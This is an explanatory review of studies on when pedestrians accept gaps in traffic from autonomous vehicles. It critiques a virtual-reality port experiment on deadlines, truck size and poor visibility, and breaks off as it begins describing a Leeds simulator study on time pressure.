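# Pedestrian gap acceptance toward autonomous vehicles: the effects of time pressure, vehicle size and poor visibility

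## What a traffic gap is and how pedestrians judge it

Pedestrian gap acceptance is a person's decision, at a road with no signal, to cross between one vehicle and the next or wait at the kerb for a longer gap. Researchers have studied it since the 1950s, mostly to improve safety. *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2022) cites World Health Organization figures showing that nearly 300,000 pedestrians die on the world's roads each year, 22% of all transport deaths. Accidents are especially common at crossings without signals, where drivers often do not give way.

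Developers of autonomous vehicles (AVs), which drive themselves with no human in control at that moment, have more recently become interested in the subject. An AV must anticipate whether someone at the kerb will step out, and developers train and test it partly in simulators with artificial pedestrians. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* that an AV may respond dangerously to real pedestrians if the simulated ones don't behave like people. The decision to cross also depends on circumstances, such as whether the pedestrian is late, whether the vehicle is a truck, and whether rain, fog or darkness makes it hard to see. The two main explanations for these effects are that urgency overrides the sense of risk and that people who perceive the traffic poorly leave themselves a safety margin. Testing either explanation requires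 a few measurements and some idea of what a person at the kerb can see.

### The measures and how they can disagree

A gap is the time, in seconds, between one vehicle passing the crossing point and the next one arriving there. Time to arrival is how long a vehicle will take to reach the crossing point at its current speed. The gap equals the second vehicle's time to arrival when the first vehicle passes. The time to arrival then decreases as the second vehicle approaches, but the gap does not change.

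An accepted gap is one in which a pedestrian crosses or says they would. The critical gap is the gap size that a pedestrian is equally likely to accept or reject. *Psychological Mechanisms in Pedestrian Road Crossing Behaviour* (Tian, 2023) describes the oldest way of estimating it, Raff's method of 1950, which uses the smallest gap that half of all pedestrians accept. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical gap differently, as one that a pedestrian would not attempt.

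Three more measures follow the pedestrian through time. Waiting time is how long they have stood at the kerb. Crossing initiation time is the delay between the gap opening and their first step. In a stream of traffic that clock starts when the rear of the leading vehicle passes; where only one vehicle approaches, Tian notes, experimenters start it when the vehicle appears, so figures from the two set-ups are not interchangeable. The safety margin, which many papers call post-encroachment time, is the time left between the pedestrian clearing the vehicle's path and the vehicle arriving:

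safety margin = gap − crossing initiation time − (width of the path ÷ walking speed)

A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.5 m wide vehicle path in 2.5 s. If they take 0.5 s to start walking, a 5 s gap leaves a margin of 2 s. This speed and delay are realistic. In *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information*, Stafford, Rodger and colleagues (2021) designed their virtual street around an average adult walking speed of 1.42 m/s, and their younger adults entered the road 0.59 s after the leading car passed.

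Suppose a second pedestrian accepts a gap of only 4 s, but starts crossing as the first car's rear bumper passes and hurries across at 2 m/s. The crossing takes 1.75 s and leaves a margin of 2.25 s, which is larger than the first pedestrian's even though the gap was smaller.

In *A Comparison of Head-Mounted Displays vs. Large-Screen Displays*, a University of Iowa thesis, people crossed the same virtual road either in a headset or in front of large screens. The headset group accepted smaller gaps, but they timed their entry more precisely, tended to walk faster and finished with somewhat more time to spare. In the experiment by Stafford and colleagues, older adults were, if anything, choosier about gaps than younger adults, but they started later (0.93 s) and had less time to spare (1.77 s against 2.28 s). The gap closed before they reached the far side in 16% of their crossings, against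 1.5% for the younger adults.

People who have waited longer tend to accept smaller gaps, according to a review by Wang and colleagues. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) reports that when a vehicle's time to arrival is longer, people are more likely to cross but also take longer to start, which uses up part of the gap. A study that reports only accepted gaps therefore does not show how close the vehicle came.

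### How experimenters record a crossing

In the cheapest method, participants watch a video of an approaching vehicle and press a button to show whether, or when, they would cross. This allows large samples. Ye and colleagues, for example, showed 603 people a platoon (a line of vehicles that travel together at set distances) of nine automated trucks. Participants pressed a button at the last moment they felt safe to cross, and the average accepted gap was 5.35 s. The gaps in the video increased in steps from 2 s to 9 s, so anyone who waited longer necessarily got a larger gap, and the study could hardly have detected the usual effect of impatience.

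In studies that use virtual-reality headsets, participants may respond by pressing a button or by walking. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) drew on an experiment in which 20 people pressed a controller when they felt safe to cross, and their viewpoint then moved across the road at 1.31 m/s. The fixed speed keeps differences in walking ability out of the data, but it also prevents participants from hurrying. Stafford and colleagues had 45 participants physically walk across a 6 m virtual road, and counted a gap as accepted once someone had gone more than 1 m. *Enhancing collision prediction in older adults via perceptual training in virtual reality* fitted the gaps to each participant's own walking speed, measured beforehand.

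A CAVE is a room with images projected on its walls and floor, in which a participant can walk through a virtual street. Cameras track the participant's head, and a computer redraws the scene to match. Here too, researchers can record the first step, the walk and the margin, which they cannot measure when participants only press a button.

In another approach, the step-back method, participants face an oncoming vehicle and decide when it is no longer safe to cross. This measures the limit of what they would tolerate, which may differ from what they would choose. *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments* (Feldstein and Dyszak, 2020) used this method with 30 people on a real road and in a headset. Some studies also repeat one task across settings. *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021) did so in a CAVE, in a headset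 and on a test track.

Earlier experiments found that participants decided more cautiously when they actually crossed than when they pressed a button to indicate that they would. Button-press studies therefore tend to overstate people's willingness to cross, and the absolute gap sizes they report are less reliable than the differences they find between conditions.

### What the eye can use

No one at the kerb can read off a time to arrival directly. What reaches the eye is an image of the vehicle that grows as it approaches. For a vehicle of width W at distance D, seen head-on, the image spans a visual angle of

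θ = 2·arctan(W/2D)

which is close to W/D, in radians, when the vehicle is far away compared with its width. If it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of W·v/(D² + W²/4), or approximately

growth rate ≈ W·v/D²

The growth of an approaching vehicle's visual angle is called looming. For a vehicle of width W at distance D and speed v, dividing the angle by its growth rate gives (W/D) ÷ (W·v/D²) = D/v, which is the time to arrival. The width cancels out, so an observer who could sense this ratio would know when the vehicle will arrive without knowing its size, distance or speed. Psychologists call the ratio tau, following David Lee's work in the 1970s. Wann, Poulter and Purcell use tau as the starting point for their tests of children's vision in *Reduced Sensitivity to Visual Looming Inflates the Risk Posed by Speeding Vehicles*.

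Tau gives the correct arrival time only if the vehicle keeps its present speed. A car 40 m away at 10 m/s has a tau of 4 s, but if it accelerates at 2 m/s² it arrives in about 3.1 s. In *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation*, participants judged accelerating vehicles as if their speed were constant, and so overestimated the time left. A light band around the windshield that signalled acceleration reduced the error. The band is a type of external display, or eHMI, which uses lights or signs on a vehicle to show people outside what it is about to do.

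Looming by itself is a cruder cue than tau, because it mixes size, speed and distance. Its dependence on size offers one possible reason for the size-arrival effect, the tendency to judge that a large object will arrive sooner than a small one that is equally far off in time. Its dependence on speed is easiest to see after a substitution. A vehicle that is T seconds away is at distance D = v·T, and putting this into the growth rate gives

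growth rate ≈ W/(v·T²)

Speed now stands below the line. At the same time gap, a faster vehicle is further away, and the extra distance shrinks the looming more than the extra speed adds to it. For a car 1.95 m wide that is 4 s from the crossing point:

| | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 33.3 m | 55.6 m |
| Visual angle | 3.4° | 2.0° |
| Growth rate | 0.84° per second | 0.50° per second |
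| Angle ÷ growth rate | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |

The two cars give the pedestrian the same amount of time to cross, but the image of the faster one grows 40% more slowly. The abstract of *Reduced Sensitivity to Visual Looming* calls this a "dangerous illusion" because an observer may not perceive the faster vehicle as approaching.

### Why a faster car gets a smaller gap

In 1953 R. L. Moore observed people crossing in front of vehicles about 60 feet away. Around 75% crossed when the vehicle was doing 5–10 mph, but only 25% when it was doing 20–25 mph. Moore concluded that pedestrians judge a gap by time, which is the right measure. When later researchers held the time fixed instead of the distance, people crossed more readily in front of the faster vehicle, which was farther away. Some took this to mean that pedestrians judge mainly by distance, but they may instead try to judge time and get it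 wrong.

Petzoldt (2014), in *On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates*, tried to separate the two. In the first experiment, 53 students did two tasks with the same three-second simulated clips of a car approaching at 30 or 50 km/h. The screen went blank when the car was between 1 and 5 s away. In one task, the students pressed a key to say whether they would have crossed at that moment. In the other, they pressed the space bar when they thought the car would have arrived. Petzoldt then fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each person's yes and no answers to find the gap at which the chance of crossing was 50%. Petzoldt calls this the mean accepted gap, and it is what this report means by the critical gap.

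The average accepted gap was 3.57 s at 30 km/h and 2.98 s at 50 km/h. If the students had judged by distance alone, they would have accepted the same 29.7 m at both speeds, which is 2.1 s at 50 km/h. Instead, they wanted 41.3 m at the higher speed. They also judged the same gap to be longer when the car was faster. When Petzoldt replaced the true gaps with each person's own estimates, the speed effect disappeared, with students accepting a perceived gap of 3.80 s at 30 km/h and 3.70 s at 50 km/h.

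In a second experiment, 44 people, half of them aged 65 to 80, watched real footage from an airfield taxiway. They again accepted shorter time gaps when the car was faster. The older group was more cautious at 30 km/h, wanting gaps about 1.6 s longer than the younger group did, but at 50 km/h the two groups wanted practically the same gap. When the analysis used perceived gaps instead of actual ones, the effect of speed shrank to less than a sixth of its size but did not disappear.

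Misjudged time is therefore a plausible explanation, though the evidence for it is weaker than the disappearance of the difference suggests. In the first experiment, the perceived gap that students accepted varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 s at each speed. The published test result implies that a true difference of 0.6 s, as large as the original effect, would have been hard to rule out. The finding also does not explain why speed would distort the estimate of time.

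Tian and colleagues looked for the answer in looming. They analysed a CAVE experiment in which 60 people aged 19 to 34 stood beside a 3.5 m lane while two cars drove past at a constant 25, 30 or 35 mph, the second one 2, 3, 4 or 5 s behind the first. Participants walked across between the cars if they felt comfortable and safe to do so. Each did 72 trials, which gave 4,270 usable ones in all. The results for the lowest and highest speeds were:

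| Gap | Crossed, 25 mph | Crossed, 35 mph | Mean margin, 25 mph | Mean margin, 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4.2% | 4.5% | −0.94 s | −1.09 s |
| 3 s | 23.6% | 27.7% | −0.34 s | −0.39 s |
| 4 s | 44.7% | 58.8% | 0.38 s | 0.29 s |
| 5 s | 69.4% | 82.9% | 1.21 s | 1.10 s |

More people crossed in front of the faster car, and those who did had slightly less time to spare. They did not walk faster to compensate, and they set off slightly later. In the 2 s gaps, the second car was on average 2.16 s away at the first step when it drove at 25 mph, and 1.98 s away at 35 mph. The first figure exceeds 2 s because some people stepped out before the leading car had fully passed. A pedestrian could have a negative margin and still be clear of the car, because the team timed crossings up to the far pavement, and a car 1.95 m wide in the middle of the lane leaves nearly 0.8 m free on either side.

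Studies of this kind usually report their effects as odds ratios. Odds are the chance of crossing divided by the chance of not crossing, so a 75% chance is odds of 3. An odds ratio compares the odds, not the probabilities, in two conditions, and 1 means no difference. Stafford and colleagues estimated that an older adult's odds of accepting a gap of a given size were 0.45 times a child's (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.96, which excludes 1). If a child had an 80% chance of accepting a gap, an older adult's chance would be 64%; if the child's chance were 20%, the older adult's would be 10%. For older against younger adults, the ratio was 0.58, with an interval from 0.27 to 1.18, which is compatible with no difference.

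Tian and colleagues fitted a mixed logistic model, which gives each participant a personal baseline on top of the average effects, because one person's 72 trials are not independent. Each coefficient in a logistic model is the logarithm of an odds ratio. The gap coefficient was 3.24 per second, so one more second multiplied a typical participant's odds of crossing by e^3.24, or about 26. The speed coefficient was 0.12 per mph, so an extra 10 mph multiplied the odds by 3.3. Increasing the car's speed by 10 mph therefore had about the same effect on the odds as lengthening the gap by 0.4 s.

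An ordinary logistic regression on the same trials gave a gap coefficient of only 1.26, an odds ratio of 3.5. The two results are consistent because each person switches from refusing to accepting within a narrow range of gaps, but that range differs from person to person, so the pooled curve is less steep than the individual curves. Coefficients from mixed models describe individuals, so comparing them directly with pooled figures from another study would be misleading.

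The looming model replaces gap and speed with a single quantity, the logarithm of the looming rate at the moment the first car has passed. The formula also allows for the car's length and for the pedestrian standing to one side of its path. The fitted coefficient was −6.47, so a looming rate 10% higher cut a typical participant's odds of crossing by almost half. By this model, a typical participant would be equally likely to cross or wait at a looming rate of roughly half a degree per second. With one parameter fewer, the model described the decisions better than the one with separate terms for gap and speed, scoring 2,119 against 2,146 on the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. It also explains why participants made different decisions at the same distance. With the second car about 45 m away, 44.7% crossed when it was 4 s off at 25 mph, but only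 27.7% crossed when it was 3 s off at 35 mph, because the car at 35 mph looms faster. The model is also consistent with the behaviour of Moore's pedestrians, since looming at a fixed distance rises with speed.

Petzoldt's data can be used for a rough independent check of the looming rule. If people stopped accepting gaps at a fixed looming rate, the accepted gap would shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of speed, from 3.57 s at 30 km/h to 2.77 s at 50 km/h. The students accepted 2.98 s at 50 km/h, which is closer to that prediction than to the 3.57 s expected if they judged by time alone or the 2.14 s expected if they judged by distance alone.

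Some of the looming model's advantage may come from its use of a logarithm, because the rival model used seconds and miles per hour without one. No one varied looming independently of speed and gap either, because every car was the same width and none slowed down. Tian and colleagues themselves caution that looming may not be the only cue, particularly when a vehicle brakes, and that the weight people give to distance and time differs between virtual streets, test tracks and natural traffic. It is also disputed whether the speed effect is an error, since Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues obtained it from a simulated pedestrian that made the best decisions it could with noisy vision.

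## The port experiment that varied deadline, vehicle size and visibility together

*Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (Che, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used virtual reality to study how people cross a container yard when they are short of time, trucks are approaching, and rain and stacked containers make it harder to see the road. The researchers chose a port because driverless trucks already share the ground with workers at some terminals, including Meishan and Mawan in China. The experiment is useful here because it tested a deadline, vehicle size and poor visibility with the same people and the same gaps. However, it varied five factors across only eight scenes, which limits the conclusions it can support.

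### Eight crossings in a virtual port

The 33 participants came from a university community and were 20 to 28 years old. Twenty-five were men and 28 were postgraduates. The team could not get access to port workers, but 24 participants had a background in shipping or transport. All participants wore headsets and moved with hand controllers instead of walking. This may have made them bolder, since *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (2023) found a significantly lower critical gap when people did not physically cross.

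In each scene, a platoon of 11 identical AVs drove past at a constant speed on a road 10 m wide. The small vehicles were 5 m long, 2 m wide and 2 m high, and the large ones were 9.5 m long, 4 m wide and 4.1 m high. Participants had to let the first vehicle pass and could then cross in any of the ten gaps behind it, which lasted 3, 4, 3.5, 5, 4.5, 6, 5.5, 7, 6.5 and 8 s, in that order. In half of the scenes they had 40 s to cross, with a visible countdown and a sound every 10 s.

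The AVs also began to brake when a pedestrian came within a set distance, which ranged from 9 m on a clear day to 5 m on a foggy night. The team used human vision as a proxy for the vehicle's camera, setting these distances by placing a printed chart in the virtual port and measuring how far away people could read it in each kind of weather and light. Where containers stood beside the road, the team also narrowed the zone to the side of the vehicle in which it would detect pedestrians. The short distances created the worst case that Che and colleagues wanted, since a vehicle at 20 km/h covers 9 m in 1.6 s and 5 m in 0.9 s.

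Three kinds of weather, day or night, containers or none, a deadline or none and two vehicle sizes make 48 possible scenes. Each participant crossed in these eight, in random order:

| Scene | Light | Weather | Containers | Deadline | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Yes | No | Large |
| 2 | Day | Rain | No | Yes | Large |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Yes | Yes | Small |
| 4 | Day | Clear | No | No | Small |
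| 5 | Night | Clear | Yes | Yes | Large |
| 6 | Night | Fog | No | No | Large |
| 7 | Night | Rain | Yes | No | Small |
| 8 | Night | Clear | No | Yes | Small |

That gives 264 crossings. After each one, participants rated from 1 to 10 how dangerous the crossing was, how likely an accident was and how bad it would have been. They also rated how much they worried that the AV might lose control.

### What moved the accepted gap

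Che and colleagues first compared the conditions one at a time, then fitted a mixed model that estimated all the effects together. The model also included the four ratings and 12 personal traits, such as age and driving experience.

A model of this kind uses a link function to convert the sum of the effects into a predicted gap. Che and colleagues do not say which link function they used, and they plot the group averages without giving the numbers. The deadline coefficient of −0.135 could therefore mean that the predicted gap is shorter by 0.135 s or, if the scale is logarithmic, by about 13% (because e^−0.135 is 0.874).

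Their other results make the logarithmic reading much more likely. In the simple comparison, the deadline accounted for 10.7% of the variation in accepted gaps. A difference of 0.135 s could account for that much only if the gaps had a standard deviation of about 0.2 s. But the gaps offered differed in steps of half a second, so more than three-quarters of all crossings would have had to use the same gap. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation would be about 20%, or 1 s on a 5 s gap. This is plausible, since Ye and colleagues found 1.43 s in their study of truck platoons.

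The table shows the results on that reading. The last column shows what each percentage would mean for someone who would otherwise accept a 5 s gap.

| Condition | Coefficient (95% interval) | Change in accepted gap (95% interval) | On a 5 s gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | −0.135 (−0.170 to −0.101) | −13% (−16% to −10%) | −0.6 s |
| Large vehicles | 0.114 (0.059 to 0.169) | +12% (+6% to +18%) | +0.6 s |
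| Rain | 0.119 (0.066 to 0.171) | +13% (+7% to +19%) | +0.6 s |
| Fog | 0.091 (0.027 to 0.155) | +10% (+3% to +17%) | +0.5 s |
| Night | 0.063 (0.005 to 0.122) | +7% (+0.5% to +13%) | +0.3 s |
| Containers | 0.025 (−0.022 to 0.071) | +3% (−2% to +7%) | +0.1 s |

The deadline, large vehicles and rain each changed the size of gap people accepted by about the same amount, though in different directions. Night had a smaller effect, and its interval only just excludes zero. Containers had no detectable effect on gap size.

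Of the 12 personal traits, only courtesy was significantly related to gap acceptance. Participants who reported more courteous behaviour in daily life, such as thanking drivers who stop, accepted slightly smaller gaps. Che and colleagues suggest that such people are more confident. A study of 603 people by Ye and colleagues, which shares several authors with the port study, found the opposite, with courteous pedestrians waiting for larger gaps. With 12 traits and 33 people, one significant result is about what chance would produce, and the larger study is the better guide.

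### Larger gaps, but no larger margins

The safety margin is the more important result, and it does not change in the same way as the accepted gaps. Its coefficients make sense only in seconds, because on a logarithmic scale they would imply that margins typically varied by a factor of more than five. The unit of the waiting-time coefficients is uncertain, so they appear here as published. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level.

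| Condition | Accepted gap | Safety margin (95% interval) | Waiting time, coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | −13%* | −0.16 s (−0.49 to 0.17) | −0.152* (−0.280 to −0.023) |
| Large vehicles | +12%* | −0.45 s (−0.98 to 0.08) | 0.055 (−0.143 to 0.254) |
| Rain | +13%* | −0.12 s (−0.66 to 0.41) | 0.083 (−0.115 to 0.281) |
| Fog | +10%* | +0.37 s (−0.23 to 0.98) | 0.060 (−0.177 to 0.296) |
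| Night | +7%* | −0.03 s (−0.59 to 0.53) | 0.041 (−0.177 to 0.259) |
| Containers | +3% | −0.49 s* (−0.97 to −0.02) | 0.249* (0.075 to 0.424) |

None of the conditions that enlarged the gap clearly enlarged the margin. The evidence was strongest for fog, where people had significantly more time to spare in the simple comparison, but the effect was not significant in the full model. The intervals are wide, so a gain of half a second at night, for example, would fit the data as well as no gain.

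Che and colleagues write in their discussion that the deadline compressed the safety margin, but they estimate a loss of only 0.16 s, with an interval that includes zero. If people took gaps about 0.6 s shorter, started at the same point in the gap and crossed at the same speed, the margin should have shrunk by the full 0.6 s. Crossing time hardly changed under the deadline, so hurried participants probably stepped out sooner after the previous vehicle had passed. Braking may also have preserved some of the margin, because an AV that slows for a pedestrian arrives later.

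Braking matters more in the container condition, the only one that significantly reduced the margin. Che and colleagues attribute the half-second reduction to the blocked view, which prevents the pedestrian and the AV from detecting each other until late and leaves both little time to react. Fog reduces visibility everywhere and gives both a reason to be careful, whereas containers hide one stretch of road. They conclude that a local obstruction is more dangerous than generally poor visibility.

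Participants took the same gaps beside containers as elsewhere and crossed them just as fast, so on the pedestrian's side the margin can have shrunk only because they entered the gap later. They did hesitate longer beside containers. Che and colleagues measured waiting from a pedestrian's "initial intent to cross" to the first step, but do not explain how they detected the intent. If this was the whole wait at the kerb and the coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, containers lengthened the wait by 28% and the deadline shortened it by 14%. If it was only a brief hesitation, the coefficients could be in seconds, which would mean that containers added a quarter of a second and the deadline cut 0.15 s.

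The AVs' software may also explain some of the lost margin. The team programmed the AVs to detect less to the side when containers were present, so braking gave less protection to pedestrians who crossed with little time to spare. Che and colleagues do not report how often the AVs braked, so the effect of this setting can't be separated from any change in how people crossed. Their advice to give port vehicles sensors that can detect people behind obstacles is sensible either way, but the half-second loss is weak evidence about pedestrian behavior.

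Pedestrians accepted gaps about 0.6 s longer in front of large vehicles, yet the estimated margin was 0.45 s shorter. Che and colleagues mention the longer distance to cross as one possible reason, and the vehicles' dimensions support this. A large vehicle was 2 m wider than a small one. If both drove along the middle of the same lane, a pedestrian had to walk another metre to get clear of the large one. At 1.4 m/s that takes 0.7 s, which is enough to cancel out the longer gap.

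The apparent effect of vehicle size could come from how the gaps were measured. Che and colleagues do not report the platoons' speed or whether they measured gaps from the rear of one vehicle to the front of the next or from front to front. At 20 km/h, the speed in the study by Ye and colleagues, a 9.5 m truck takes 1.7 s to pass and a 5 m vehicle takes 0.9 s. If they measured gaps from front to front, a nominal 5 s gap between trucks at that speed would leave the road open for 0.8 s less than a 5 s gap between small vehicles. Participants who wanted the same opening would then have had to choose a longer nominal gap before trucks. This 0.8 s difference is larger than the whole measured effect of vehicle size, so the effect may not show that people were more careful around trucks.

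The abstract's claim that participants also waited longer for large vehicles holds in the simple comparison, where vehicle size accounted for 1.8% of the variation in waiting time. In the full model, the difference is small and not significant.

The study also reports that women kept a margin 1.03 s longer than men (95% interval 0.40 to 1.67), and that the margin grew with age and driving experience. However, only eight participants were women, and ages ranged only from 20 to 28. The margin model also estimated no variation between participants beyond their recorded traits, so it treated the 264 crossings almost as if 264 different people had made them. This can make differences between people look more certain than they are.

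### The conditions that frightened people most

Che and colleagues conclude that poor visibility and large vehicles raised perceived risk and that this prompted people to accept larger gaps. The ratings do rise in those conditions, but they don't match the gaps. These are the shares of the variation that each condition accounted for in the simple comparisons:

| Condition | Rated danger | Accepted gap |
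|---|---|---|
| Night | 31.2% | 3.7% |
| Large vehicles | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Fog | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Containers | 12.9% | no significant effect |
| Deadline | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| Rain | no significant effect | 2.5% |

Night alarmed participants far more than anything else but changed their gaps only a little. Participants also felt that containers were dangerous, but they accepted the same gaps beside them. Rain did not significantly change how dangerous a crossing seemed, though participants thought an accident in the rain would have worse consequences. Rain increased the gaps they accepted as much as large vehicles did.

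Similarly, in the full model, which controlled for the conditions, none of the three risk ratings significantly predicted the accepted gap. Rated danger came closest, with a coefficient of 0.026 and an interval from −0.002 to 0.053. This is surprising because Ye and colleagues found that perceived risk was the strongest predictor of the gap. However, their participants all watched the same video, so their result reflects differences between people, while the port result largely reflects differences between scenes.

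Participants gave their ratings after they had crossed, so the ratings are hard to use as evidence of what people felt when they chose a gap. Someone who had just had a close call presumably rated the scene as more dangerous, which would hide any tendency for frightened people to choose larger gaps.

Including the ratings in the full model causes another difficulty. If darkness makes people nervous and nervous people wait for larger gaps, a model that holds nervousness constant removes part of the effect of darkness. The standard errors reflect this overlap between ratings and conditions. Night and the deadline each applied to half of the scenes, so in a balanced design the model should estimate both equally precisely. Yet the standard error is 0.030 for night and 0.018 for the deadline, which barely affected the ratings. Adjusting for the ratings may also be why the full model no longer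 shows a longer wait before large vehicles.

People took smaller gaps under the countdown, although it had little effect on how dangerous the crossing seemed. This fits the idea that urgency overrides risk, but the order of the gaps allows a simpler explanation.

### A countdown against growing gaps

The ten gaps add up to 53 s. Leaving out the time that each vehicle takes to pass, they open at these moments after the first vehicle has gone by:

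| Gap | Opens at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 s | 3 s |
| Second | 3 s | 4 s |
| Third | 7 s | 3.5 s |
| Fourth | 10.5 s | 5 s |
| Fifth | 15.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Sixth | 20 s | 6 s |
| Seventh | 26 s | 5.5 s |
| Eighth | 31.5 s | 7 s |
| Ninth | 38.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Tenth | 45 s | 8 s |

If the 40 s countdown began as the first vehicle passed, the 8 s gap opened 5 s after the deadline, too late to use. The 6.5 s gap opened with 1.5 s left, which is not enough time to cross a 10 m road. Crossing at 1.4 m/s takes 7.1 s, so participants had to set off within 32.9 s, and the 7 s gap was only just usable. An earlier start to the countdown, or the time long trucks take to pass, would have made that gap unusable too.

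Removing the last gap accounts for little of the effect. If most people took gaps of around 5 or 6 s, they crossed well before the deadline. Removing that gap could lower the average by 0.6 s on its own only if about 60% of participants took a 7 s gap when they would otherwise have waited for 8 s.

A more serious problem is that the gaps grew, as they did in the video that Ye and colleagues used. Each gap was on average half a second longer than the one before it, so the deadline effect of about 0.6 s is what one would expect if hurried participants left roughly one gap sooner. This makes leaving sooner nearly the same as accepting a smaller gap. Showing whether people under time pressure accept gaps they would otherwise reject as too small, or simply want to wait less, would require gaps in random order. The same problem affects the results for trucks, rain, fog and night, because anything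 that made people wait longer tended to move them on to a larger gap. Every scene also seems to have used the same order of gaps, so after a few trials participants could have learned to expect longer ones.

The experiment does include a way to tell the two apart. Che and colleagues inserted a few shorter gaps among the growing ones, an idea they credit to *Modelling the effects of stress on gap-acceptance decisions* (Paschalidis, Choudhury and Hess, 2018). That study found in a driving simulator that stressed drivers were more likely to accept a gap. A pedestrian who takes the first gap that meets a fixed minimum would cross only in a gap of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 s. Anyone who crosses in a gap of 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 or 6.5 s has accepted a shorter gap than one they had just refused. Paschalidis and colleagues point out that this can happen because tolerance for risk changes during the wait.

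If the countdown gradually lowers the shortest gap people will accept, more people should cross in these shorter gaps in the hurried scenes than in the others. If people only have a lower minimum from the start, there should be no such increase. Che and colleagues do not report how many people crossed in each gap, but their recordings must include this information.

*Over time and under pressure*, another experiment with AVs, placed the AV 40 or 80 m from the pedestrian instead of using growing gaps. It compared people under time pressure with a separate group who were not, and varied the vehicle and the weather.

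### Why eight scenes cannot separate every effect

Running 8 of 48 possible scenes is a standard way to save time, called a fractional factorial design. JMP's *Fractional Factorial Designs* explains that such designs usually mix the effect of one factor with the interaction between two others. The port experiment balances its factors well. For example, half of the night scenes and half of the day scenes have a deadline. But no two of the eight scenes differ in only one factor. Scene 8 differs from scene 4 both in being at night and in having a countdown.

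The pattern behind this becomes clear when the scenes are sorted by light and weather:

| | Clear weather | Rain or fog |
|---|---|---|
| Day | No deadline (scenes 1 and 4) | Deadline (scenes 2 and 3) |
| Night | Deadline (scenes 5 and 8) | No deadline (scenes 6 and 7) |

Participants had to hurry only when it was dark with clear weather or light with wet or foggy weather. The deadline effect is the difference between the two diagonals of this table. A researcher would calculate the same difference to test whether darkness and bad weather together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

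Suppose that darkness adds n to the accepted gap (on the logarithmic scale), bad weather adds w, the two together add a further c, and the deadline adds d. Relative to a clear day, the other three cells are n + d, w + d and n + w + c. The model's estimate for the deadline is half the difference between the two diagonals:

½ × [(n + d) + (w + d) − (n + w + c)] = d − c/2

The published −0.135 is therefore an estimate of d − c/2. If the deadline had no effect, c would have to be 0.27, which means that rain or fog at night enlarged the gap by about 31% beyond the separate effects of darkness and weather. The estimates for night and weather each include an added c/2. Subtracting it would leave darkness alone *shrinking* the gap by about 7%, and rain or fog alone shrinking it by 2% to 4%. That is hard to believe, and earlier simulator studies also found that hurried pedestrians take smaller gaps,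 so the deadline very probably did reduce the gap. The size of the reduction is less certain, and the published estimate could be too large or too small. If pedestrians who have already allowed for the dark add little more for fog, c is negative and the true reduction is larger than 13%. With c at −0.10, for example, it would be 17%.

One of the paper's main claims, stated in its abstract, is that "time pressure undermines compensatory behaviors", meaning that people in a hurry no longer accept larger gaps to make up for seeing less. Testing this requires measuring how much rain enlarges the accepted gap with and without a countdown. The experiment had no scene with a countdown in clear weather, so the claim can't be tested with its data.

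The model also has no term for an interaction between the deadline and visibility. It adds their effects together, so its estimate of how much rain enlarges the gap is the same 13% whether or not a countdown is running. By its estimates, a hurried participant facing trucks in the rain (scene 2) still wants a gap 10% larger than an unhurried participant facing small vehicles on a clear day (scene 4). The data show that a deadline makes gaps smaller and poor visibility makes them larger, but not whether one effect weakens the other. An extra scene that added a countdown to scene 4 would have isolated the deadline's effect in clear daylight and provided the missing baseline for the comparison.

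The estimate for vehicle size has the same flaw. Large vehicles appear either with containers or in bad weather, but never with both and never on a clear day with an open view. The estimate of 12% therefore includes half of any interaction between containers and weather. If participants who had already allowed for the rain made no further allowance for the containers, the estimate would be too high.

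## Time pressure: what a deadline does to the gap people accept

In the port experiment by Che and colleagues, people accepted smaller gaps under the countdown. But the gaps kept growing, so a smaller gap also came earlier, and the results do not show whether hurried people take gaps they would otherwise refuse or simply want to wait less. Other experiments show more clearly how time pressure affects crossing decisions.

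A deadline gives a pedestrian a reason to cross sooner from the moment they reach the kerb. Impatience builds up during the wait, even in people who have no deadline. Distraction takes attention off the road, and a distracted person may not be in a hurry. A late commuter can also be impatient and distracted by a phone, so researchers have to separate the three effects deliberately.

The idea that urgency overrides risk assumes that hurried people accept smaller gaps, that those gaps put them in more danger, and that they accept the danger because risk matters less to them when time is short. But hurried people could also accept smaller gaps because they look less and misjudge the traffic, because they walk faster and so need less time to cross, or because they judge the risk as before but mind the delay more.

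### Three-second gaps in the Leeds simulator

The most detailed evidence comes from a University of Leeds study, *Impacts of visual and cognitive distractions and time pressure on pedestrian crossing* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2022). Sixty people aged 18 to 68 stood beside a single 3.5 m lane in a CAVE, a room-sized virtual reality simulator, while cars and vans drove past at a constant 30 mph and never gave way. Each participant crossed eight times with no extra task, eight times under time pressure and eight times with each of two distractions. For the time-pressure crossings, the team asked them to cross "as quickly as possible, but maintain a safe behaviour and do not run", and two timers showed how long they had taken so far.

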